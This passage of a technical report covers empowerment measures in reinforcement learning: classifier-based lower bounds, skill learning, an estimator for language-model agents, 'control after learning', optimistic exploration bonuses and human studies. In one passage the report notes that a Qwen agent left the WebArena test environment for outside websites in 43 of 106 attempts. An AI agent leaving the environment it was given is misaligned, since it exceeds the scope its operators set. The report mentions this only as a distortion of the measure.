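Few people defend this view as a claim about which control matters. More often, effective empowerment is what a method computes. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* calls it "on-policy empowerment" and treats it as a lower-bound estimate of the capacity. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduces empowerment as a drive towards states with the most control. It then presents skill learning as an application of empowerment, without mentioning that skill-learning methods score a set of skills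 rather than a state. Ji and colleagues point out in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that these methods optimise only effective empowerment, including those whose inventors describe them in terms of empowerment.

### Guessing the skill from the outcome

In a large world, the usual way to estimate effective empowerment is to train a classifier to predict which skill the agent was following, given where it started and ended. If the classifier predicts well, the skills must lead to different places.

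Let z be the label of the skill, which the agent draws with probability p(z | s₀) in the starting state s₀, and let s₊ be the final state. Mutual information is symmetric, so it equals the reduction in uncertainty about the skill that comes from seeing the final state:

$$I(Z;S_+ \mid s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p(z \mid s_0, s_+) - \log_2 p(z \mid s_0)\right].$$

The average is over many episodes in which the agent draws a skill, follows it and reaches a final state. The second term is easy to compute because the designer knows how often the agent draws each skill. The first is hard to compute because it contains the true probability of each skill given the starting and final states.

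The classifier supplies a substitute, q(z | s₀, s₊). Adding and subtracting log₂ q splits the information into two parts:

$$I(Z;S_+ \mid s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(z \mid s_0, s_+) - \log_2 p(z \mid s_0)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q)\right].$$

The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities of the skills and the classifier's guesses, and it is never negative. To see why, take any final state and use the fact that ln x is at most x − 1 for every positive x. Setting x = q/p and averaging over the true probabilities p gives

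$$\sum_z p \ln\frac{q}{p} \;\le\; \sum_z p\left(\frac{q}{p} - 1\right) = \sum_z q - \sum_z p \;\le\; 0,$$

where the sums run over the skills that could have led to that state. The divergence is the left-hand side with its sign reversed, apart from the change to base 2, so it is zero or more. Dropping it leaves the variational lower bound:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(z \mid s_0, s_+) - \log_2 p(z \mid s_0)\right] \le I(Z;S_+ \mid s_0).$$

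The bracketed expression is the agent's reward at the end of each episode. Its average is less than the true information by the amount that the classifier's guesses diverge from the true probabilities.

As an example, suppose an agent has four skills and uses each equally often. Two always take it to the left and two to the right, so the true mutual information is one bit. An untrained classifier gives each skill a probability of 0.25, and every reward is log₂(0.25/0.25), or zero. A perfect classifier that sees the agent on the left gives 0.5 to each of the two skills that lead there, and every reward is log₂(0.5/0.25), or one bit. An overconfident classifier might give 0.9 to one skill of each pair and 0.1 to the other. The agent then receives 1.85 bits for the first and −1.32 bits for the second, an average of about 0.26. A single reward can exceed the true information, but the average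 cannot. (This holds for the average over all the episodes the skills could produce. On a small set of episodes that it has memorised, a classifier can score higher.)

Training improves both sides of the inequality. A better classifier closes the gap, and skills that lead to more distinct places raise the true information. In one of their grid worlds, Gregor and colleagues gave an agent 30 equally likely skills and pushed it in a random direction after 20% of its steps. The reward was log 30 + log q, where q is the probability the classifier gives to the skill the agent used. It is close to its maximum of 4.9 bits when q is near 1 and very low when q is near 0. The agent learned skills that took it to different, well-localised parts of the grid. But the number of skills sets the maximum, so the agent can't score above 4.9 bits however much control it has.

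The classifier also rewards differences of any size. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues trained a simulated ant-like robot with many joints. In one variant of their method, the classifier and the skills settled on small perturbations that were easy to tell apart, which gave high mutual information without meaningful behaviour.

### From action sequences to skills

Mohamed and Rezende applied this bound to empowerment in 2015, crediting it to David Barber and Felix Agakov, who derived it for general information problems. In their version, the label is a whole sequence of actions rather than a skill. The classifier, which they call a decoder, predicts the first action from the start and end states, then each later action from those states and the action before it.

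Their goal was potential empowerment, since they also adjusted how often the agent would choose each sequence to maximise the bound. For a given decoder, the bound is largest when the agent favours sequences the decoder can recognise from their results. They had to limit how spread out the choices could be, because otherwise the bound can grow indefinitely in some models.

Mohamed and Rezende checked their estimates against the exact calculation in worlds with at most 400 states, using sequences of five actions and images of 20 by 20 pixels. In a world with two rooms, they fitted a line with a slope of 1 that lay about 0.12 bits below the exact values and accounted for 90% of the variation. Their estimate is a lower bound, so one would expect it to fall slightly below the exact value.

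Gregor and colleagues kept the bound but replaced the action sequence with a closed-loop skill. An agent can carry out a fixed action sequence without any learning, but a skill starts as an arbitrary label, and training determines what the agent does when it samples that label. The estimate therefore reflects how much the agent has learned so far.

An agent's present control can come very close to the maximum. In one test, the agent saw pairs of handwritten digits and could raise or lower either digit, after which the environment drew a random image of the new digit. There are 60,000² possible pairs of images, but the agent controlled only the digits, which form 100 pairs. After training, its estimated control was 4.6 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), which corresponds to 99.5 distinguishable outcomes.

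Later skill-learning methods kept recognisable skills but changed which outcomes the classifier receives. *Diversity Is All You Need* (2019) uses all the states a skill visits, *Dynamics-Aware Unsupervised Discovery of Skills* (2020) uses the next state given the current one, and METRA (2024) and contrastive successor features (2025) use single transitions. Most of these methods train their skills from a fixed or nearly fixed starting state. The skills can also help find empowered states, but this requires a second policy.

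### Effective empowerment of language-model agents

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) makes the most direct use of effective empowerment as a measure of ability. A language-model agent acts through text, for example by choosing which link to click on a web page. Benchmarks for such agents usually require people to write tasks and decide what counts as success. Song and colleagues instead propose measuring how much the agent's actions determine what it observes later.

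EELMA estimates effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between the agent's next action (rather than a skill label) and a state some random number of steps ahead, averaged over the states the agent visits. It converts each piece of text into a list of numbers and trains two scores. The first rates how well a later observation fits the current observation, and the second rates how well it fits the current observation and action together. Each score is trained to pick the observation that actually followed out of a batch that also contains observations from other episodes. The second score minus the first estimates, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the action made the later observation. The average of this difference is the estimate of empowerment.

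Each score comes from a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds is not in general a lower bound, so the guarantee from the classifier derivation doesn't carry over. Some of the estimates are negative, even though mutual information can't be.

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA in text versions of a five-by-five grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between three rods. Both are small enough to calculate the true empowerment by counting. The Spearman correlation between EELMA's estimates and the true values was between 0.80 and 0.94, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely. EELMA also performed well when another language model rephrased the grid descriptions. Its results on the rephrased puzzle were mixed. In one comparison its error was smaller than that of counting on the same text, but in another its average estimate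 fell to 0.025 bits, when the true value was 0.295.

In both games, estimated empowerment rose and fell with average reward as the researchers changed the model, its memory and its instructions. Removing the instruction to reason step by step before acting lowered the estimate from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle. The researchers also used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to calculate the capacity, which is the most empowerment the game permitted. With more boxes or disks, the agents achieved a smaller share of that capacity and earned less reward.

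The results are weaker on more realistic tasks. Song and colleagues tested four models on WebArena, a set of copies of real websites where agents carry out tasks: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. The correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94 on three of the sites, but there was no clear relationship on the fourth, a shop. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39. That is better than simpler measures such as the variety of pages visited, none of which exceeded 0.16, but it leaves most of the ranking unexplained.

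The choice of reward also matters. Song and colleagues used discounted reward, which gives less credit for slow successes. The OpenAI models scored as follows on the copy of the discussion site Reddit.

| Model | Tasks completed | Discounted reward | Estimated empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.7% | 0.015 | 0.42 bits |
| GPT-4o | 14.2% | 0.054 | 0.71 bits |
| o3 | 17.1% | 0.032 | 0.39 bits |

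GPT-4o has the highest reward and the highest empowerment, which supports the measure. But o3 has the lowest empowerment of the three models, even though it completed the most tasks. Its successful attempts took about 20 steps on average, compared with about 14 for GPT-4o. Even the high correlations are modest evidence, because there are so few models on each site.

The second realistic test was τ-bench, in which agents handle customer-service requests by calling software tools. On airline requests, empowerment rose with the size of the Qwen model, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did reward. On retail requests, where the models completed only 3–7% of tasks, empowerment fell as model size increased. The smaller models invented many kinds of invalid tool calls and received many kinds of error message. Their empowerment estimates were high because their actions determined what they saw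 next.

Similarly, on the copy of Reddit, Qwen left the test environment for outside websites in 43 of 106 attempts, which raised its estimated empowerment without helping it with the tasks. In these cases, the agents did control what they observed, so the estimates were not simply errors, but most of that control was useless for the tasks.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* provides two tests that help to explain such results. Both concern the information that an agent's behaviour carries about its goal. This information is zero if the agent behaves the same way whatever its goal, and it doesn't change if someone rewires the controls so that every goal leads to the wrong outcome. An agent that always goes right when told to go left, and left when told to go right, transmits a full bit but never succeeds. This is harmless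 for skills with arbitrary labels, because researchers can rename them, but it matters when they use the amount of information as a measure of competence.

The other test shows that recorded behaviour can also understate ability. An agent with a single goal may always do the same thing and so score zero, however skilled it is. Song and colleagues gave their agents many different goals so that their behaviour would vary. Their figures therefore depend partly on the goals they chose, even though the estimator never saw the goals or rewards. Drawing skill labels at random avoids this problem, but only for agents that have labelled skills.

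Within these limits, EELMA can identify consequential actions that nobody has marked in advance. In a version of the shop's administration site that required a login, GPT-4o with a one-step memory found the password page and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing a valid password scored 0.154 bits on average, while typing an invalid one scored −0.112. The models in all these experiments are now old, so the results are better evidence about the estimator than about what current agents can do.

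### An agent that stays in Room A

Present control does worse as a guide to where an agent should go, because it keeps the hallway agent in Room A, where it has mastered four outcomes, and away from Room B, where it has mastered two. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* likewise notes that an agent that maximises the information between its actions and the next state could remain in a small area with many states to switch between.

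A defender can reply that the agent's score in Room B rises as it practises there, and overtakes its score in Room A once it has mastered a fifth outcome. Gregor and colleagues observed this kind of growth in a six-by-six grid with blocks. The agent at first learned only to go to different cells, then learned to push the blocks as well, without being told to. With three blocks, its estimated control eventually reached 7.1 nats, or about 1,200 distinguishable outcomes.

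But the blocks were in the same small room as the agent, so it could come across them while practising something else. Room B is behind a door, and the agent has to give up a little present control to go in. Suppose each new outcome takes 100 episodes of practice. An agent that stays in Room B needs 300 episodes to master three more outcomes and overtake Room A. An agent that chooses the room with the higher current score, but visits Room B at random in 1% of episodes, needs about 30,000. Without the random visits, it never masters them. The reply fails when the agent's present score determines where it practises. It can work if a designer starts the agent in Room B, if exploration takes the agent there often enough, or if skills from Room A transfer to Room B.

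The problem is less severe when effective empowerment only trains skills from a fixed starting point. Suppose every skill begins in the hallway and lasts long enough to reach an outcome in one of the rooms. The agent can then reach six outcomes, four in Room A and two in Room B, which gives it about 2.6 bits. Mastering the rest of Room B would raise this to more than four bits, so the objective favours practice there, although rewards in unfamiliar places start low. This depends on the agent having enough skill labels. With 30 it can improve, but with only four, the outcomes in Room A already give it the maximum of two bits, so it gains nothing by learning to use Room B.

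## The view that empowerment should count control the agent will gain by learning

Maximizing either potential or effective empowerment would not lead the hallway agent to Room B, where practice would give it four bits of control. The case for going there comes from one paragraph of the 2016 paper by Gregor and colleagues, who want an agent to choose states by the control it expects to have after learning.

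### The argument from usefulness

The argument begins with the premise that an option is worth nothing to an agent that can never learn to use it. The outcomes behind the lock should then add nothing to Room C's score, which rules out potential empowerment as a guide to where the agent should go.

The argument also depends on the premise, which Gregor and colleagues leave unstated, that an option has value to an agent that can't use it yet but will learn to. A first-year medical student can't remove an appendix, and neither can a school friend who went to work in a shop. A measure of present skill gives both the same score for surgery, although the student may be operating within ten years. If that difference should count, effective empowerment is the wrong measure too.

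An agent learns by practising where it is, so when it chooses where to go, it also chooses what it will learn. It should therefore compare destinations by what it will be able to do in each after practising there. By this measure, an agent in the hallway should choose Room B, where it would eventually have four bits of empowerment.

The premise about unlearnable options is hard to dispute for an agent that works alone, but potential empowerment can still be useful to others. A locksmith who can open the door, for example, has good reason to care what is behind it. The unstated premise is easier to challenge. Future control is worth having only if the agent lasts long enough to acquire and use it, and the argument includes no penalty for the time the agent spends unskilled. If each new outcome in Room B takes 100 episodes to master, an agent with 50 episodes left should go to Room A.

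The paper's algorithms do not implement its argument. In the first, the classifier that sets the reward predicts poorly in a new place, so the reward there is low. Gregor and colleagues point out that the agent ought to visit such a place, because it might offer a new option, but the low reward discourages it. Their second algorithm eases the problem by training the classifier on any experience, including random exploration, but the reward still reflects what the agent can do at the time.

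### A definition that includes the learner

Gregor and colleagues gave no formula for control after learning, so the notation here is this report's own. Let σ₀ be the agent's current set of skills, which covers both what the agent does under each skill label and how often it picks each label. Let L be its learning rule, which turns old skills and new experience into new skills, and let σₙ be the skills it has after n units of experience, such as n episodes. With $\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(s;\sigma)$ for the effective empowerment that skills σ achieve at state s, control after learning is

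$$\mathcal{C}_n^L(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(s;\,\sigma_n)\big].$$

The average is over luck, because the same learner can have different experiences and come away with different skills.

When n is zero, σₙ is just σ₀, and the formula gives the agent's effective empowerment now. Potential empowerment is a ceiling, because it is the maximum over all permitted sets of skills and σₙ is one of them. No single result of learning can exceed that figure, so the average can't either:

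$$\mathcal{C}_n^L(s) \le \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s).$$

This holds only if the permitted class includes everything the learner might end up doing. In the "dangerous" grid world, for example, an agent that learns to react to what it observes can have more control than the open-loop maximum.

If n episodes are always enough for a learner to find the best skills for s, every possible σₙ achieves the potential figure, and so does the average. A learner that keeps improving without ever finishing may only approach that figure. Other learners can never reach it. One with only 30 skill labels, for example, stays below five bits even if someone opens Room C. The gap between an agent's starting point and the potential figure can also be wide. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) warns that the empowerment of a current policy can be a very weak bound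 on the achievable maximum. More experience doesn't always narrow the gap, because a learner that overwrites old skills with new ones can lose control at s while it practises elsewhere.

In the hallway, control after learning depends heavily on n. Suppose again that each new outcome in Room B takes 100 episodes to learn. Suppose also that the lock in Room C has a million equally likely codes, that the agent tries a different one in each episode, and that it can use all 256 outcomes as soon as the door opens. The probability that it has found the code after n attempts is n in a million, so its expected control is eight bits multiplied by that probability. The table gives control after learning, in bits, for an agent that spends all its episodes in one room.

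| Episodes | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 200 | 2 | 2 | 0.002 |
| 300 | 2 | 2.3 | 0.002 |
| 1,400 | 2 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Room A is best for an agent with fewer than 200 episodes, Room B for one with 200 to half a million, and Room C for one with more. So whether an agent is "unable to learn" the code depends on how long it has, and the premise about unlearnable options excludes Room C only for agents with limited time. Rooms B and C tie at half a million episodes, but Room C is riskier, because it gives eight bits or nothing with even odds, while Room B gives four bits for certain.

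### What the value depends on

Unlike potential empowerment, control after learning depends on who is learning, for how long, and where.

Suppose two agents stand on the same spot in Room B with the same two skills, but only one can store new skills. After 1,400 episodes, the agent that can learn has four bits of control and the other still has one. L therefore has to include everything that affects what an agent learns, such as its memory, learning algorithm and way of exploring.

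The number of episodes doesn't fully describe the agent's experience either. If the agent spends all 1,400 in Room A, its control in Room B stays at one bit. The order in which it learns skills can also matter. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the example of a robot that should learn to grasp an object before it learns to put the object in a box. A robot that tries to learn the second skill first will waste much of its practice.

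A single step can change how much control an agent has. In the T-shaped maze, looking at the cue raises the agent's control, and entering an arm removes it. *Active Inference* generalises from this that exploration increases empowerment, but also that an agent needs some empowerment to gain information at all. The claim that exploration increases empowerment holds only if exploring leaves the agent free to use what it finds.

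A state's score also depends on where one measures control. The formula scores a state by what the agent will be able to do from that state. A flight simulator therefore scores poorly, because a trainee can't fly anywhere from inside it, however much they learn about flying real aircraft. Scoring the simulator by the control the trainee will later have in a cockpit would fix this, but it requires predicting where the trainee will go. The wording of the 2016 paper fits the formula better than this alternative, although its argument from usefulness applies equally to skills that an agent learns in one place and uses in another.

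### Whether the definition is circular or unbounded

The definition can seem circular. What an agent learns depends on where it goes, and under this view where it should go depends on what it will learn. Counting the experience down breaks the circle. With no episodes left, the agent's value is its effective empowerment, and nothing in that definition refers to future learning. With one episode left, the agent can compare the places where it might spend the episode by the effective empowerment it would have afterwards. With two left, it can compare them by the one-episode values, and so on. Reinforcement learning routinely defines the value of a state in this way, from the values of the states that follow it. (Carrying out such a plan is a separate problem.)

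An agent's control after learning can't exceed its potential empowerment, even if the agent can always learn more. In a world with N distinguishable states, no amount of learning takes an agent above log₂ N bits. On the infinite grid, an agent with a five-step horizon never exceeds 5.93 bits, because practice improves what it does within that horizon but doesn't lengthen it. Control after learning is unlimited only where potential empowerment is unlimited, as in a continuous world without noise.

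A more serious difficulty is that the definition doesn't fix n. Any of the three rooms can come first, depending on the number of episodes chosen. For a learner that eventually masters everything, the measure approaches potential empowerment as n grows, so it again counts the control that the argument was meant to exclude. An agent's known lifespan or a researcher's fixed training budget provides a natural value for n. Without either, one must choose n in addition to the horizon that every version of empowerment already requires.

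Adding up control over the agent's whole life, instead of counting only its control at the end, also accounts for the time it spends unskilled. In the example, Room B gives more control than Room A from episode 300 onwards, but its total passes Room A's only after about 563 episodes. An agent that lives for 400 episodes would therefore choose Room B if it compared final control, but Room A if it compared totals.

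### How this differs from rewarding curiosity

Many intrinsic rewards already encourage agents to learn, so counting control after learning might not seem new. Novelty rewards encourage an agent to visit states it has rarely seen. Information gain measures how much an observation improves the agent's model of the world. Learning progress, in the version Gregor and colleagues discuss, measures how much learning improves the agent's ability to compress its experience.

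All of these reward some aspect of getting to know the world, whereas Gregor and colleagues want the agent to control it. An agent can do either without the other. An agent watching a film on a loop can eventually learn to predict every frame, but it has no control over the film. Many standard algorithms learn which actions lead to reward without learning to predict what the world will do, and they can still control it very well. In one of the paper's experiments, the researchers added two randomly moving objects to a grid with four rooms. The agent could see the objects, but they had no effect on it, and it reached the same estimated control with them as without them.

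The difference is clearest for an agent that has finished learning. After 1,400 episodes in Room B, the agent can predict and bring about all 16 outcomes, so its information gain and learning progress there are both zero. If it has visited all states equally often, novelty doesn't favor any of them. An agent that seeks only these rewards has no reason to stay. Control after learning is still four bits, because the agent can still bring about all 16 outcomes.

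Rewarding the agent for the rate at which its control improves fails in the same way, and it also leads to a different choice at the start. Suppose the hallway had a fourth room, where the agent couldn't yet control anything but could learn to bring about either of two outcomes. Practising there would raise its control from zero to one bit, while practising in Room A would add nothing to the two bits it already has there. An agent rewarded for the rate of improvement would therefore choose the new room, while one rewarded for its control after learning would choose Room A.

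Curiosity may nevertheless help an agent gain control. In *From Curiosity to Competence*, Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) simulated agents in a grid with walls, slippery ice and deadly lava. Each agent learned its own model of the grid over 10,000 steps, initially assuming that every outcome of an action was equally likely. The agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most states but often died, because it kept returning to the ice to learn the ice's random effects and slid into the lava. The agent rewarded for one-step empowerment stayed where it started and never died. Its model assigned almost no empowerment to unfamiliar places, which is probably why it didn't visit them.

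An agent that received the sum of the two rewards explored most of the grid and learned to avoid the ice, which is roughly how an agent seeking control after learning should behave. The sum is not a measure of that control, though, because it would also reward the agent for watching the looped film. As the agent finishes learning, the information gain fades and leaves only present control, which by then is about all the control the agent will get.

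### Evidence from people

Several studies suggest that people care about control. Finding out which kind they care about is harder, because it requires a situation where the three measures lead to different choices.

In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (2023), Brändle, Stocks and colleagues analysed more than four million moves by 29,493 players of the online game Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine elements two at a time to try to create new ones. There are 720 elements to find, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work. The researchers defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can produce in combination with others, rather than as a channel capacity. For example, "human" leads to 83 elements and "alien" to one.

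Players were more likely to use a newly created element immediately if its value was high. To approximate players' intuitions, the researchers trained neural networks to guess which combinations would work and what they would produce. In a regression on players' choices, empowerment values based on these guesses had a coefficient of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for a preference for rarely used elements. Some of this effect reflects a preference for combinations that work. When the researchers compared successful choices only with other successful combinations, and failures only with failures, empowerment under the game's true rules had a much smaller coefficient of 0.08, though it was still clearly above zero.

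They also ran two versions of a similar game with paid participants: 97 people saw the usual names and pictures, and 98 saw nonsense names and scrambled pictures. The rules and each element's potential were the same in both versions. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 with the usual names and pictures and −0.05 with the altered ones, so potential that players couldn't foresee did not guide their choices. Those players may still have wanted empowering elements but had no way to recognise them.

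The game doesn't provide a way to separate the control players already have from control they could learn. Players can combine two elements without practice once they think of trying it, and their ideas came largely from what they already knew about the world. Brändle and colleagues note that their model doesn't include any learning of the game's structure.

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, studied 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults as they learned to play Crafter, a game in which players gather materials, make tools and fend off monsters. Each person played for up to 20 minutes, with no stated goal or visible score. The researchers used each player's observations to calculate "experienced empowerment", which is the one-step capacity from actions to next states, summed over all states. Actions the player had not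 tried and states the player had not reached counted as offering little control.

Children and adults with higher experienced empowerment reached more of the game's milestones, such as making a pickaxe. Experienced empowerment rose steadily during play, while the variety of states that players visited rose quickly and then levelled off. These results show that people gained control as they learned, but not that they were seeking it. The measure is a sum over states, so it grows whenever a player reaches a new state and finds that different actions have different effects there. Players also reach milestones by reaching new states, so some correlation was likely whatever the players wanted. And because the measure depends only on past experience, a player who walks up to coal for the first time hoping to learn to use it gets the same score as one who wanders there by accident.

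Yiu, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction*, tested preferences more directly. They showed 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three machines that made stars. The first made stars of the same size whichever slot a person used, the second made bigger stars from bigger slots, and the third made stars of random sizes. The choice of slot affects size only on the second machine, where the three slots give log₂ 3, or 1.58, bits of control.

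When the researchers asked which machine the participants would keep for work, 49% of the children and 75% of the adults chose the one with matching slots. For play, the figures fell to 31% and 59%, and the children's choices were spread about evenly over the three machines. In a second study, with 66 children and 60 adults, one machine gave control over size but varied brightness at random, and the other did the reverse. When the task was to make things bigger, 73% of the children and 80% of the adults chose the machine that controlled size, and similar majorities chose the other machine to make things brighter.

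These are good tests of whether people recognise control, but all three measures predict the same choices because participants had already seen what the machines did and using a slot takes no practice. The children's choices for play are more ambiguous. A child might choose the random machine because they suspect it has a hidden pattern and want to learn to control it, or because they like surprises. *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* notes that earlier research found children more likely than adults to seek out uncertainty.

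Yiu and colleagues also argue that the best way to gain empowerment is to build a better causal model of the world, and that learning an accurate one will "necessarily" increase an agent's empowerment. The first claim fits the case for counting control gained by learning, but the second is too strong. Someone who fully understands the random machine still can't control it, and someone who learns that they can't fly ends up believing they have less control than before.

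Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, come closer to measuring control after learning. Their "representational empowerment" is a channel capacity whose inputs are edits to an agent's own model of the world and whose outputs are the models it could have later. In their experiment, 70 people worked out causal rules linking the properties of several flasks. At each step, participants chose which property to change and how finely to observe the flasks. Finer observations were noisier. Participants chose the medium level of detail in 43% of cases, and more often in later tasks. Representational empowerment predicted the chosen level of detail better than ordinary empowerment or information gain did, but ordinary empowerment best predicted which property people changed.

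This suggests that people consider what a way of looking at the world will let them do later. However, representational empowerment is a maximum over every possible sequence of edits, so it measures how far a model could develop rather than how far a given person can expect to develop it.

An experiment more like the hallway could tell the three kinds of control apart. Participants would choose among a familiar machine with a few outcomes they have already mastered, an unfamiliar one that offers more after some practice, and one with many outcomes behind a code that nobody could find in the time available. Those who care about control after learning should choose the unfamiliar machine when they have plenty of time, and switch to the familiar one when they have too little time to practise.

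## Whether an agent can estimate control it has not yet learned

An agent that sought the control it would have after learning would need some idea, before going through a door, of how much control it could gain by practising on the other side. The usual estimate of control is misleading here because it depends on the classifier as well as the agent. Gregor and colleagues found with their first algorithm that a classifier with no experience of a new place gives low rewards there, which drives the agent away.

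Suppose an agent has 16 skills and uses each equally often. Its reward is log₂ q + 4 bits, where q is the probability that the classifier gives to the skill the agent used. In a familiar place, the skills reliably lead to four outcomes, with four skills for each. A trained classifier can narrow the skill down to four candidates, so q is 1/4 and the reward is 2 bits. In an unfamiliar place, all 16 skills lead to different outcomes, so the agent's true control is 4 bits. But if the classifier has not been trained on that place and gives each skill a probability of 1/16, the reward is zero.

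An untrained neural network may also make a confident guess, which costs the agent even more when it is wrong.

| Probability given to the right skill | Reward in the unfamiliar place |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | −2.6 bits |
| 1/16 | 0 bits |
| 1/4 | 2 bits |
| 1/2 | 3 bits |
| 1 | 4 bits |

The unfamiliar place gives a higher reward only once the probability passes 1/4. The classifier needs examples from that place to reach that probability, but the agent has little reason to go there and collect them. Overestimates correct themselves, because the agent goes to a new place that looks better than it is, the classifier trains on what happens there, and the reward falls to its proper level. This is the usual argument in reinforcement learning for optimism about unfamiliar places.

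In the example, the agent already has the skills, and only the classifier still has to learn. Room B is harder because the agent has mastered only two of the room's 16 outcomes, so even a perfect classifier would yield an estimate of one bit there. To estimate the control an agent will have after learning, a method has to correct for both the classifier's incomplete learning and the skills the agent still lacks.

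The second algorithm of Gregor and colleagues can also train its classifier on random moves, because the classifier predicts the agent's individual actions from the final observation instead of predicting an arbitrary skill label. They tested it in a 25-by-25 grid with four rooms, where an agent that moves at random for 25 steps ends up about five cells from its starting point and rarely gets through a door. The trained agent went straight through the doors and averaged 6.0 nats, or about 403 distinguishable end points. Random moves probably sufficed because every new cell borders a familiar one. They would help much less if reaching a new place took a long, exact sequence of actions.

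### Optimism about unfamiliar places

Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, called the problem "pessimistic exploration" and traced it to two sources of uncertainty that the reward treats alike. A classifier can be uncertain which skill the agent is following because several skills lead to the same state. The skills then have to change, since more data won't reduce the uncertainty. The classifier can also be uncertain because it has had few training examples from that state, in which case more visits will help.

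They proposed a bonus that compensates the agent for uncertainty due to too few visits. It requires several classifiers with different random starting values. In states that the agent often visits, the classifiers learn to agree, while in new states they may still differ. With N classifiers, the bonus for a state s is

$$H\Big(\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(\cdot \mid s)\Big) - \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i H\big(q_i(\cdot \mid s)\big),$$

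which is the entropy of the average guess minus the average entropy of the guesses. Take two classifiers that both give even odds to skills 1 and 2. The average guess has an entropy of one bit, and so does each separate guess, so there is no bonus. If instead one classifier is certain of skill 1 and the other is certain of skill 2, the average guess still has one bit of entropy but the separate guesses have none, so the bonus is one bit.

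In the unfamiliar place from the example, 16 classifiers might each assign all their probability to a different skill. Their average prediction is then spread evenly across the skills, so the ordinary reward is still zero, but the agent gets a bonus of 4 bits, more than the 2 bits it could get in the familiar place. As the agent keeps returning, the classifiers learn to recognise the skills, the bonus falls to zero and the ordinary reward rises to 4 bits. The bonus depends on the classifiers starting with different predictions. If all 16 started by spreading their probability evenly, the agent would get no bonus.

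Strouse and colleagues tested the bonus in a grid with four rooms and 104 cells. The agent had 128 skill labels and started in a corner. It followed each skill for 20 steps, long enough to reach 103 of the cells. Without the bonus, agents never learned more than the equivalent of 30 distinct skills and barely left the first room. With the bonus, they explored all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills, or about 90 in the best runs. Using several classifiers without the bonus helped only a little. The bonus also increased the number of skills learned across 57 Atari games.

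The bonus doesn't predict how much control a place will offer. The 16 classifiers could disagree just as much about a dead end where every skill leads to the same cell, and the agent would get the same 4 bits on its first visit. The rewards for the two places would differ only later, once the classifiers guessed evenly among the skills in the dead end, leaving both the bonus and the ordinary reward there at zero. A much cruder bonus, which rewarded the agent more for cells where it had rarely ended up, worked about as well in the four rooms. Both bonuses get the agent to make the visits needed to train the classifier, and the estimate of control improves only with those visits.

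In Atari games, which have too many states to count, the researchers compared their method with random network distillation, a popular novelty bonus that rewards states where one network fails to predict the output of another. The novelty bonus didn't help, and its best weight was about zero. They suggest that such bonuses suit tasks with a fixed reward, whereas the reward for skills keeps changing as the classifier learns. So it can matter what the agent is uncertain about, even if a simple count is good enough in a small grid.

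*Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) points out another weakness: the skills share a bonus that they can use up. Suppose skill 1 is the first to enter a new room. The classifiers train on its visits until they all predict skill 1 for that room. When skill 2 arrives, it earns little bonus because the classifiers rarely disagree, and little ordinary reward because they predict skill 1. A room with space for many skills can therefore end up with only a few.

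### Rewarding a better estimate of empowerment

Another approach is to reward an agent for improving its estimate of empowerment, as Becker-Ehmck, Karl and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Exploration via Empowerment Gain*. An agent with this reward looks for experience from which it can learn more about its influence on the world. In their view, the criterion brings together novelty, surprise and learning progress, because a new or surprising observation earns reward when it improves the estimate.

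In tests in simple grid worlds, the agent still set out to explore the whole space, but it concentrated on regions where it perceived itself to have more influence. It avoided traps that would limit its control and areas that were more random. An agent that seeks only novelty would have no reason to treat a trap differently from any other unvisited cell.

An agent can, however, improve its estimate of control without gaining any. Suppose it believes that it would have three bits of control behind a door, and finds a brick wall there. Its estimate is now three bits more accurate, but it has no more control than before. If it enters Room B and revises its estimate from zero to one bit, it has corrected a smaller error but found a much better place to practise. A reward for accuracy alone would favour the brick wall. The agent in the grid worlds instead preferred regions of greater influence,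 and that preference has to come from something other than accuracy.

Becker-Ehmck's (2022) doctoral thesis, *Latent State-Space Models for Control*, describes the criterion as tied to the agent's "current capabilities to act", and the preferred regions as those where the agent has greater potential to realise its influence. These descriptions place the criterion somewhere between present and future control. It gives the agent a reason to learn where doing so would reveal its influence, which is closer to the 2016 argument than a general novelty bonus is. But it rewards a step of learning and doesn't estimate how much control the agent would have after a thousand more steps. The thesis describes this work as at a "theoretical and conceptual stage", so the grid worlds are the only experimental evidence for it here.

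### Learning skills and seeking empowered states together

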